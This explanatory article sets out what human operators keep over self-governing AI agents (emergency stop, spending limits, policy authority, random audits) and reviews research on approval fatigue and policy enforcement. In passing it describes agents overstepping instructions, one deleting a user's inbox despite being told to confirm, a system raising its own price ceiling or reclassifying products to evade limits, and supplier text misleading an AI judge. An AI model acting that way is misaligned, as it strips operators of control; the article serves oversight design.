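# What Humans Keep When an AI System Governs Itself: Emergency Stop, Spending Limits, Policy Control and Random Audits

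## What is a self-governing AI system, and what does its human operator keep?

A self-governing AI system chooses, carries out and checks its own actions within policies that people have set, without a person approving each one. It is usually an AI agent, which is an AI model with software that lets it use tools, accounts and other programs. A company might let an agent answer customers' emails, repair servers or buy stock for days before a person looks at the results.

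A policy is a standing rule on what the system may do, must do or must refer to a person. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the system and is responsible for what it does. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model. If a shop runs an agent on one of OpenAI's models, the shop is the operator and OpenAI is the developer. A laboratory that runs agents on its own models is both.

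The operator of a self-governing system no longer decides on individual actions, but can keep an emergency stop, hard spending limits, authority over the policies, and the right to audit any action at random.

### Approving, watching, and leaving it alone

Two other ways to keep a person involved are more familiar. In one, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it, which works badly at large volumes. In the other, the system acts without waiting while a person monitors it and intervenes when something looks wrong. A self-governing system needs neither this approval nor this monitoring. People exercise judgment beforehand through the policies, afterwards through the audits, and in between through the emergency stop.

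The same product can run in more than one of these ways. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn the approvals off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to watching the agent as they gain experience. That seems right for programmers at a keyboard, but it doesn't apply to an agent that works through the night, because nobody is there to interrupt it.

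### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by the role left to the user in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They use "operator" to mean a user who directs the work personally, which is narrower than using it to mean the organisation that deploys a system and is accountable for it.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
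| L1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plan and direct all the work |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks with the user | Edit the plan, take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads the work, asks for expertise and preferences | Give feedback, pause the agent, request changes |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone, turns to the user when it cannot go on or when an action is consequential | Approve or refuse, name in advance the actions that need approval |
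| L5 | Observer | Plans, acts and works around obstacles alone | Read the activity log, press an emergency off-switch |

To show that the levels are a matter of design, Feng and colleagues give an agent the same model, tools and computer at every level. Each time, the user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At L1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At L4, it researches alone but asks the user for a password at a login screen and for confirmation of the report's format. At L5, it delivers the finished report.

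So an agent's autonomy can differ from its capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every step has little autonomy, while a simple one that runs calculations unattended in the background has a lot. Somebody chooses the level of autonomy, and can choose a lower one. Autonomy scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels to sort agents by risk, traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles.

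The observer at L5 can only read a log and press an emergency stop switch, and cannot give the agent new input or change its course. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of such agents outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors compound over many steps when nobody intervenes. They make exceptions for agents in a closed environment, such as a simulation, and for work so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

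A self-governing system under all four controls isn't quite an L5 agent, because its operator can rewrite the policies, which an observer cannot do, and a spending limit applies even when nobody is reading the log. A policy can also require the system to refer certain actions to a person, which puts it at L4 for those actions. The "user" in the five levels is whoever makes the request, which can be another AI agent. Even then, the operator is a person or an organisation.

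### An idea from 2001

The idea of computer systems running themselves under human policies predates today's AI by two decades. In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, proposed "autonomic computing" in a speech at Harvard, because corporate computer systems were becoming too complex for people to administer by hand. He took the name from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described systems that would configure, optimise, repair and protect themselves, and compared them to "natural self-governing systems" from cells to economies. People would still supply the goals and constraints. The two IBM researchers warned that such a system would reduce human error in daily operation but greatly magnify the consequences of any error in the goals. They also warned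 that an attacker who managed to alter the policies would gain far more leverage than in an ordinary system. By the time *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart, 2005) laid out the field, eliciting policies from people and expressing them in a form that machines could follow had become a branch of research.

The word "self-governing" has drawn an objection. In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, the engineer Rahul Chandel called for AI that enforces compliance rules on itself at machine speed. A reader answered that governance requires a separation of powers, and compared the proposal to letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. Chandel replied that people would define the rules and the AI would only execute them, with kill switches and human review as part of the design. This still leaves open who makes sure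 that the system follows the rules, since Chandel would build the enforcement into the system itself. A system's checks on its own work are useful, but an operator who has nothing else can't independently verify that it follows the rules.

### How self-governing are today's products?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the best survey of the market. It documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 and places them on the five levels. Autonomy depended heavily on the type of product.

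Twelve of the 30 are chat assistants with tools. The basic ones work at L1 to L3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message. Five are browser agents, which click and type on web pages for the user and mostly run at L4 to L5. Perplexity's Comet, for example, gives the user little chance to intervene once it has started. The other 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows. An employee sets up an agent with the platform's help, working at L1 or L2. Once deployed, the agent often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by a new email or a database change with no person involved. Staufer and colleagues name six platforms where this happens, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise. These deployed business agents come closest to the self-governing system defined above.

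Levels also vary within a single product. Perplexity's ordinary search assistant is at L2 and its Deep Research mode is at L5, so a user can move across most of the scale by switching modes.

The controls have not kept pace. Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that act autonomously have none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, operators can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. For 12 of the 30, the researchers found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. In the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the same team counts 13 agents at "frontier levels of autonomy", only four of which disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

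The researchers based these figures on public documents and did not test the products, so some products may have undocumented stop buttons. They included only agents that reach at least L2, so the 30 are more autonomous than AI products in general. Several of the products will have changed since the study.

How people use a product also differs from what it permits. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls (single requests by a model to use a tool) from its business customers, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures cover only Anthropic's traffic from late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic's own model classified the data.

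*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, says that most agents are not fully autonomous and repeats a 2025 claim that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. The evidence supports the first statement, but the second is hard to reconcile with business agents at L5, unless "fully autonomous" means more than running without a user.

### From decision to effect

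Whether a control can work depends on where it is placed. Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI system to buy stock, and the warehouse is running low on printer paper.

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model the stock figures, its instructions and a list of the tools it may use. One of the tools places orders.
2. The model replies with a tool call: a structured message that names the ordering tool and fills in the supplier, the item, the quantity and the price. Nothing has happened in the world yet.
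3. At the enforcement point, a place outside the model, software compares the call with the policies. It lets the order through, blocks it or holds it for a person.
4. If the order passes, the harness runs the code that sends it to the supplier from the wholesaler's account. Only now does the action take effect.
5. The harness returns the result to the model, which goes on to the next item.

OpenAI's programming guide *Function calling* describes the same exchange without the policy check. The model produces the call, and the application's code executes it. The harness therefore determines which of the model's proposals become actions. For this reason, United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the harness as a layer of governance as well as engineering.

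The wholesaler can write a price ceiling into the model's instructions, where it holds as long as the model follows them, or set it at the enforcement point, where it holds whatever the model proposes. The second option works only if every purchase has to pass through that point. If the same agent can also open a web browser, it may be able to order from the supplier's website, where nothing checks the price. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* makes the general point that training the model well is not enough, because an attacker can still exploit a badly configured harness, a tool with too many permissions or an exposed environment.

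### The four controls

An emergency stop, or kill switch, lets the human operator halt the system at once, whatever it is doing. An abrupt halt can itself do damage, for instance by leaving a payment half made, so the stop should bring the system to a safe state, in which neither the system nor the halt causes further harm.

The human operator can set a hard or soft limit on the system's spending. A hard limit blocks any action that would exceed it. A soft limit only sends a warning, and the system can keep spending while the warning goes unread.

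The operator decides what the system is allowed to do by writing, changing and withdrawing policies. Controlling the system this way, instead of approving individual actions, is called policy-level governance.

In a random audit, a person or an independent process fully checks randomly chosen actions, so the system cannot predict which ones will be checked. The audit rate is the share of actions checked this way. The auditor compares the system's log with the invoice, the delivery and the bank statement to establish what the system really did.

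The four controls are nominally separate, but they may all run on the same harness or depend on the same administrator's password, so one fault can disable several of them at once. Engineers look for shared causes of failure like these whenever a design relies on more than one safeguard.

For the wholesaler, the figures are as follows. They are invented, and round for the sake of easy arithmetic.

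| The wholesaler's purchasing system | |
|---|---|
| Orders | 1,000 a day |
| Average order | $200 |
| Largest order allowed | $2,000 |
| Fastest pace allowed | 20 orders a minute |
| Hard limit on spending | $250,000 a day |
| Random audit | 30 orders a day |

The wholesaler is the operator, so it also writes the purchasing policies and holds the emergency stop. Nobody at the company sees an order before it goes out unless a policy refers it to a person.

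## Why not have a person approve every action?

Approving every action takes a lot of time. If a buyer at the wholesaler needs two minutes to check an order against the stock figures and the supplier's prices, a day's 1,000 orders take 2,000 minutes. That is more than 33 hours, or most of the working day for five people. The work also arrives unevenly. The wholesaler allows the system to propose up to 20 orders in a minute, and one reviewer needs 40 minutes to check that many.

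The wholesaler could afford this review. At $30 an hour, it would cost about $1,000 a day, or half a percent of the orders' $200,000 value. Approval is therefore slow and dull for a purchasing system, but feasible. It is much less practical for agents that take hundreds of small steps, or when one person reviews several agents at once, which is where fatigue compounds, according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026). Even if the wholesaler hires the five reviewers, it still has to find out how many bad orders they would catch, and the research on that is discouraging.

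### Reliable systems and inattentive supervisors

Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983, long before AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. For example, somebody who has only ever clicked "approve" may not see that an order for 400 boxes of toner is wrong, but a buyer who has ordered toner for ten years can.

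Later research separated two ways supervision weakens, and Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both in 2010. Automation bias means people defer to a system's recommendation when they should be looking for information themselves. Complacency means they monitor the system less closely because it has been reliable. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Better AI may not solve this problem, because a system with fewer errors gives its reviewers less reason to look for them.

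The same researchers then ran an experiment with 36 programmers, who each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained an error that made the automatic tests fail in two others. In the remaining two, the tests did not detect the error, so the programmer could find it only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or trying further cases. Although the researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions, the programmers fixed only 28 of 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the error unfixed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

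A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. Those 11 tasks come from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Skill seemed to help, as Bainbridge would have expected. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The participants reviewed finished code, which isn't quite the same as approving an action before it happens, but they had more time and better tools than most approvers get.

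### What approval rates can and cannot show

In August 2026 Anthropic began switching new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from manual approval to "auto mode". In this mode a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, does most of the approving. Anthropic justified the change with usage figures. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Many users had already arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

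An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that anyone was careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Usage data don't show which commands people should have rejected. A comparison within the same product is more informative. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject 39% of the plans. Part of the gap must exist because people can dislike a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, but it suggests that they read a plan more closely than the fiftieth request to run a command.

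The figures on experienced users, who approve everything automatically twice as often as new users yet interrupt more, are open to a similar doubt. Anthropic interprets them as growing trust, but notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may be people adjusting the settings to a preference they always had. Interviews and a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit more than trust. People described giving up on review because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The figures also cover only one company's product, used mostly for programming, so a buyer reviewing purchase orders might behave better or worse.

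Letting agents act without review can cause problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working with files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking. In 31, the user saw a prompt that didn't include enough information to decide.

### Planting a dangerous request

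Anthropic reports a study of how well people review permission requests, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, so they knew which request was bad. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

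Anthropic had an interest in justifying a product change, and the testers risked little because the code wasn't theirs. Someone protecting a company's live database would presumably do better than 13.6%. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for these factors to explain all of it.

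Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The classifier also misses real mistakes more often than planted ones. In Anthropic's test on 52 actions in which Claude had actually overstepped its instructions, the classifier let 17% through. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do catch some of these actions.

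Better information helps reviewers but slows them down. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

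| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Time for 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 4.5 hours |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 6.5 hours |
| The user's instructions and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 10.7 hours |
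| The same facts, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 9.2 hours |

The last column is simple multiplication and assumes that nobody slows down or tires. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts well brought a further gain, but this could be chance, with only 20 people per screen. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the two most informative screens.

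Half of the requests these volunteers saw were bad, which gave them an advantage the wholesaler's reviewers would lack. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 daily orders are bad. Reviewers who performed as well as the group with the best screen would stop about four of them, but would also refuse about 140 good orders. No business would tolerate that for long, and the reviewers would learn that nearly every order is fine and approve more of everything, including the bad orders. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare.

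### Approval as reassurance

Requiring human oversight may be worse than useless if people can't do the job. Ben Green has argued that such rules can legitimise systems that people cannot oversee. An organisation appoints a reviewer to satisfy the rule, and the system goes into use because a person is nominally in charge. If the reviewer can't detect the system's errors, the rule has made the system easier to introduce but no safer, and the reviewer can be blamed when something goes wrong. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) have a related worry in *Regulating AI Agents*. They consider the approach to oversight in the European Union's AI Act ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

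Reviewers can be reassured too, even when they let through many actions they should have blocked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve or block each action. In a second group, a model approved the actions that looked harmless and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set a rule in advance (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action. The first group blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and the third group about 40%, yet participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

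Green's argument is a good reason to distrust a rule that merely requires a human in the loop, but it doesn't show that human review is always ineffective. An organisation can test its own reviewers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, suggest sampling finished work and asking the reviewers to reconstruct what happened and where they could have intervened. The wholesaler could also plant a few false orders each week, as in the study of the 1,053 testers, and count how many its reviewers refuse. If they refuse only one in seven, the wholesaler shouldn't claim that a person checks every purchase.

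### When approval works

It can still make sense to ask a person to approve an action that is rare, hard to reverse and would do serious harm if it went wrong. Anthropic argues that its classifier does better than the typical user, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Considering one important decision carefully is very different from working through a queue of approvals while tired. But the approval has to meet several conditions.

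A person must be asked to approve only a few actions, so software has to decide most cases. Yan's first group had only 18 decisions to make and did far better than Anthropic's testers, although the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and leave the rest to a person. Actions are sorted by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them.

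The reviewer needs enough time and has to use it. Yan's first group spent about 142 seconds reviewing all 18 actions, or about eight seconds on each. In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. If a wholesaler gives its buyer two minutes to review each order but complains when orders go out late, the buyer will soon spend only a few seconds on each.

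The reviewer also needs enough information, and it shouldn't come only from the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls this an independent basis for judgment. A request to run "python3 setup.py", an example from the study of file reports, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. For a purchase order, the stock count from the warehouse system and the last price paid would be useful.

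Finally, the reviewer must have real authority to refuse, both in the organisation and in the software. Reviewers lack that authority if they have to justify every delay to a manager or if the agent can get around their refusal. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, then saw it start deleting messages from her real inbox. She had given the requirement only as an instruction to the model, when it should have been applied at the enforcement point.

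For the wholesaler, a first order from an unknown supplier might meet all these conditions, as might a contract with a large nonrefundable deposit. There might be five such cases a day, so the buyer could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in an hour and a quarter.

### Where the attention goes instead

That leaves about 995 orders that no person sees in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues against this, because reviewing results afterwards misses errors and testing beforehand can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, so supervision has to take place while the agent works. These premises are sound, and they show that something must check actions before they take effect, but not that a person must do it 1,000 times a day. The experiments with planted requests suggest that a person would do it badly. Software at the enforcement point can compare every order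 with the price ceiling at any hour, without lapses in attention. It will miss foolish orders that comply with every rule, which is one reason to keep people involved in other ways.

The operator can spend its time on the policies, the spending limit, the emergency stop and the random audits. Policies free up that time only when they settle decisions in advance. Yan's third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Auditing a sample is much less work than approving every order. At ten minutes each, the wholesaler's 30 audited orders take five hours a day. The auditor can also check them against the invoice and the delivery, neither of which exists yet when a person has to approve an order.

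## What does it mean to govern by policy, and who may change the policy?

A careless approval affects one of the wholesaler's orders, but a mistake in a purchasing rule can affect hundreds.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose the buyer wants to see every first order from an unfamiliar supplier. Turning that wish into a working control takes four steps.

1. The buyer writes the rule in plain language: "Ask me before ordering from a new supplier."
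2. Someone turns the sentence into a test that a machine can run. "New" might become "not on the list of approved suppliers". This step settles questions that the sentence left open, such as whether a supplier becomes new again after a change of owner.
3. The system proposes an order, and the enforcement point runs the test before the order goes out.
4. The enforcement point allows the order, blocks it or refers it to the buyer, and records which version of the rule it applied.

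Most orders fall under several rules, which can lead to different decisions. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a framework, AgentBound, for combining them. It checks the agent's permissions, the owner's signed rules, and the receiving website's description of what the action does and whether anyone can reverse it. Each check results in "permit", "review" or "deny", and AgentBound applies the strictest result. A person can approve an action marked "review" but cannot override a "deny".

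At the wholesaler, a $1,500 order from an unknown supplier is under the $2,000 ceiling but still goes to the buyer because of the supplier rule. The buyer can't approve a $2,500 order unless someone with the authority to change the ceiling does so. This is inflexible, but it prevents a tired reviewer from letting orders past the limits.

AgentBound also issues a signed receipt for every decision. The receipt identifies the exact policy version, so an auditor can rerun the decision later. AgentBound's guarantees hold as long as every consequential action passes through the check and nobody has stolen the signing keys.

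In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a policy layer outside the agent on simulated robots. Across 1,000 randomised trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. It was less effective when conditions changed during an action. The robots still continued unsafely in 22.2% of those cases, compared with 100% without the layer. A purchase order is sent in an instant, so the wholesaler depends mostly on the check made beforehand. Other methods that checked actions beforehand did so about as well.

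### Three kinds of policy

IBM researchers working on autonomic computing distinguished policies by how much each leaves the system to decide. *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, by Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, describes action policies, which prescribe what to do in a given situation, and goal policies, which set a result and let the system work out how to reach it. A utility function leaves even more to the system. It assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the system looks for the outcome with the best number.

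| Kind of policy | The wholesaler's policy for printer paper | What the system still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Action | When stock falls below 40 boxes, order 60 boxes from Supplier A | Nothing |
| Goal | Keep at least five days' sales in stock | When to order, how much and from whom |
| Utility | Minimise the purchase cost plus $40 for every customer order that goes unfilled | All of that, and whether running out is sometimes worth it |

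An action policy is the easiest kind to check, but its author has to know the most. The buyer has to know that 40 boxes will last until the next delivery. If Supplier A doubles its price, the system will keep ordering from it until somebody changes the rule.

A goal policy separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones, but it gives the system no basis for choosing the better of two acceptable results. Five days' stock and fifty days' stock both satisfy the policy in the table, and so does paying $30 a box when another supplier charges $27.

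With a utility policy, the system weighs price against delay. Suppose Supplier A can deliver 60 boxes tomorrow for $1,800, while Supplier B charges $1,620 but takes three days. If the system expects three unfilled customer orders while it waits, and the policy counts each as a $40 cost, Supplier B's total is $1,620 + 3 × $40 = $1,740, so the system chooses Supplier B. With five unfilled orders, the total would be $1,820, and it would choose Supplier A.

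The $40 figure is hard to set. If a disappointed customer actually costs the company $70, Supplier A is the better choice even with three unfilled orders, and few buyers could say which figure is right. Kephart acknowledged that people find utility functions difficult and awkward to specify, and thought they would not be truly useful until someone developed better ways to find out what people prefer. Utility functions are more practical where a contract already puts a price on outcomes. In the data centre that Walsh and colleagues built, a utility function could reflect the payments and penalties in a customer's service agreement. Software then calculated what each possible number of servers would be worth to each application and divided the servers to maximise the total value.

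The three kinds of policy also differ in how easily an enforcement point can apply them. It can test an order against an action policy by looking at the order and the stock figure. For a goal policy, it also needs a sales forecast. A utility function forbids nothing, because it only gives a terrible order a low score, and the score may be high if the forecast is wrong. The wholesaler would therefore be wise to give the system a goal or a utility function and add simple restrictions, such as the $2,000 ceiling and the list of approved suppliers.

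### Code or a language model as the judge

Ordinary code can apply a rule, or a language model can read the rule and the proposed action and judge whether they fit.

Code suits rules about price, quantity, supplier and time. It always gives the same answer for the same order, and the wholesaler can test it on old orders before relying on it. A persuasive explanation from the agent can't get a $2,500 order past a limit of $2,000 per order. But code checks only what its author thought to check. The same limit would block a single order of $3,800 but allow two orders of $1,900. The author can add a check on the daily total per supplier, but only after realising it's needed.

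A language model can apply a rule that can't be reduced to a few fields in a form, such as "buy only what the business needs". For example, it might flag an espresso machine in an order for toner. But its verdict can change with the wording, and a dishonest supplier could mislead it with text in a product description. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code is such a judge, and it misses some real oversteps. A judge that runs on the same model as the agent may also miss what the agent misses. Ruan and Zhang (2026) point out in *AgentCity* that when several agents repeat a task to check one another, a shared model makes their errors coincide, so their agreement proves little.

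Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, suggest using code for explicitly restricted behaviour and a model for ambiguous cases. They haven't evaluated the design. In their own example, an email agent has to get a person's approval "after email is generated", and a language model reads the activity log to decide whether an email has been generated, even though code could check this. If the model gets it wrong, the person may never receive the request.

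A safer arrangement lets the model make the outcome stricter but never more lenient. Code checks the order first. The model can then refer an order that the code has allowed, but cannot release one that the code has blocked. If someone fools the model, the wholesaler is no worse off than with code alone. The drawback is that the model will refer some orders needlessly. If it refers 1% of good orders, the buyer has about ten more to look at each day.

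### How well do agents follow written policies?

Many rules are never checked at an enforcement point, either because nobody has translated them into a form software can check or because they concern tone and judgment. These rules stay in the agent's instructions and work only if the model follows them.

The best-known test of this is τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2024. One model plays a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline, with a written policy and access to a database, and another plays the customer. At the end, software compares the database with the state it should be in. GPT-4o, among the strongest models of the time, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. Yao and colleagues also measured how often an agent solves the same task in all eight of eight attempts, and the rate for shop tasks was below 25%. A company with thousands of customers needs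 that consistency because its agent should refuse an improper refund every time.

Scores have risen a great deal. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 88.9% on the retail tasks of the successor, τ²-bench, and 98.2% on the telecom tasks. More capable models have appeared since, but even 98.2% would mean 18 faulty orders a day for the wholesaler, and 88.9% would mean 111. The comparison is rough, because a failed task isn't necessarily a broken rule (the agent may have misunderstood the customer) and buying toner may be easier than handling complaints. It still suggests that written instructions, though good enough for preferences, are too weak to enforce a price ceiling.

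### Why the system must not hold the pen

Suppose the price ceiling blocks an order that the system needs to complete its task. If the system's account can also edit the file containing the ceiling, the system could raise the ceiling as just another step in the task, without anything people would call bad intent. A limit that the system can rewrite holds only while the system has no reason to exceed it, which is when the limit isn't needed.

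The enforcement point should therefore read its policies from a location the agent's account can't write to. AgentBound stores each version of the owner's rules as a signed file that nobody can alter. To change the rules, the owner issues a new version.

Anyone who controls the data a rule depends on can change what the rule allows in practice, so protecting the rules alone is not enough. If the system can add names to the list of approved suppliers, it can approve any supplier without changing the supplier rule. Similarly, if the system assigns product categories and one category is exempt from the ceiling, it can avoid the ceiling by placing a product in that category.

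There is a case for giving the system some say in the policy. It works while people are asleep, and it may be the first to run into a gap in the rules. Ruan and Zhang also draw on research by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, which found that people comply better with rules they have made themselves than with identical rules imposed on them. Nobody knows whether this carries over to AI agents. Ruan and Zhang designed an experiment to find out, but had no results when they published the design. The finding matters less where an enforcement point blocks forbidden actions, because the operator doesn't need the system to comply willingly.

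The wholesaler can get most of the benefit by letting the system propose any change but make only small ones itself. For example, the system might adjust the reorder point for paper within a range of 30 to 60 boxes, while a person decides on everything else.

### Protected rules and separate powers

Some rules should be harder to change than others. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) applies this idea to buildings where agents act for tenants, owners and operators with conflicting interests. Ordinary rules would cover tariffs, comfortable temperature ranges and access rights. A constitution would take precedence over these rules and determine how anyone may change them. It would bind every agent, regardless of who built the agent, and would be harder to amend than the ordinary rules. A digital twin, a continuously updated computer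 model of the building, would test each command, and only commands that followed the rules would reach the equipment.

Ghoroghi treats the difficulty of amending each rule as a design decision. If a rule is too easy to change, somebody in a hurry will remove a protection that turns out to matter, but if it's too hard, the building is stuck with a rule that no longer makes sense. The digital twin can also be wrong, because sensors drift and models contain mistakes, so he asks who audits it and what recourse people have when it wrongly blocks a command. These are open questions in a research agenda, and he reports no trial of the system.

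AgentCity is a more detailed design for an economy in which agents with different owners trade on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Its rules form three tiers. The foundational rules set the purpose and the hard constraints, and only people can change them. The procedural rules set how decisions are made, and in the current version the agents can't change those either. The agents write only the working rules for particular tasks, such as budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds. A proposal needs at least five sponsors and a vote in which 60% of agents take part. Software then checks the result against the foundational rules and rejects it if, for example, it exceeds the budget.

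Ruan and Zhang separate the powers as well as the rules, so that agents legislate, software executes, and people adjudicate. The agents decide what work gets done but not the standards others judge them by. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a related design in which a committee of stakeholders, ethicists and legal experts helps write a charter that overrides even a consensus among the agents.

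In AgentCity the human adjudicators can freeze operations, impose sanctions and amend the foundational rules, so Ruan and Zhang restrain them too. The panel needs at least five members, and preferably seven. No adjudicator may be the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same type, or take part in a decision involving an agent they have a stake in. Each adjudicator also puts down a deposit, which two-thirds of the panel can vote to take away.

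On a panel of seven adjudicators, each deposits a seventh of the value at stake, and taking away a member's deposit requires five votes. Ruan and Zhang calculate that buying the panel would cost a briber between 67% and 80% of the value at stake, depending on the panel's size, and five-sevenths, or 71%, for a panel of seven. But bribing three members would cost much less and would be enough to protect them from losing their deposits, because the four honest members couldn't reach five votes. The design adds a watchdog mechanism but still assumes that enough adjudicators are competent and act in good faith. Ruan and Zhang concede that human oversight otherwise becomes a rubber stamp.

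AgentCity has the adjudicators govern one another, which only partly answers the question of who governs them. Adding a panel above them would raise the same question about that panel. The chain of oversight eventually has to end with people who answer to somebody outside the design, such as a company's owners or a court.

A wholesaler could do all of this without a blockchain. It could let the purchasing manager change price ceilings alone, but require a second signature and a day's delay for any change to who may amend what. The delay gives somebody time to notice a change made with a stolen password.

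### What the author did not foresee

Even a perfectly protected rule can be a bad one. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare instructions for AI systems with contracts. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every circumstance. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and writing it all down would cost too much. Suppose a company pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and there is a vase in the way. The worker walks around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it. People fill such gaps with custom, common sense and a sense of what a court would decide, none of which a machine has if it only pursues its written objective.

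The comparison is less exact than it was in 2018. Today's language models have learned a good deal about custom from their training text, and most would probably avoid the vase. But code at an enforcement point has no common sense, and people can't hold the model to an expectation they never wrote down.

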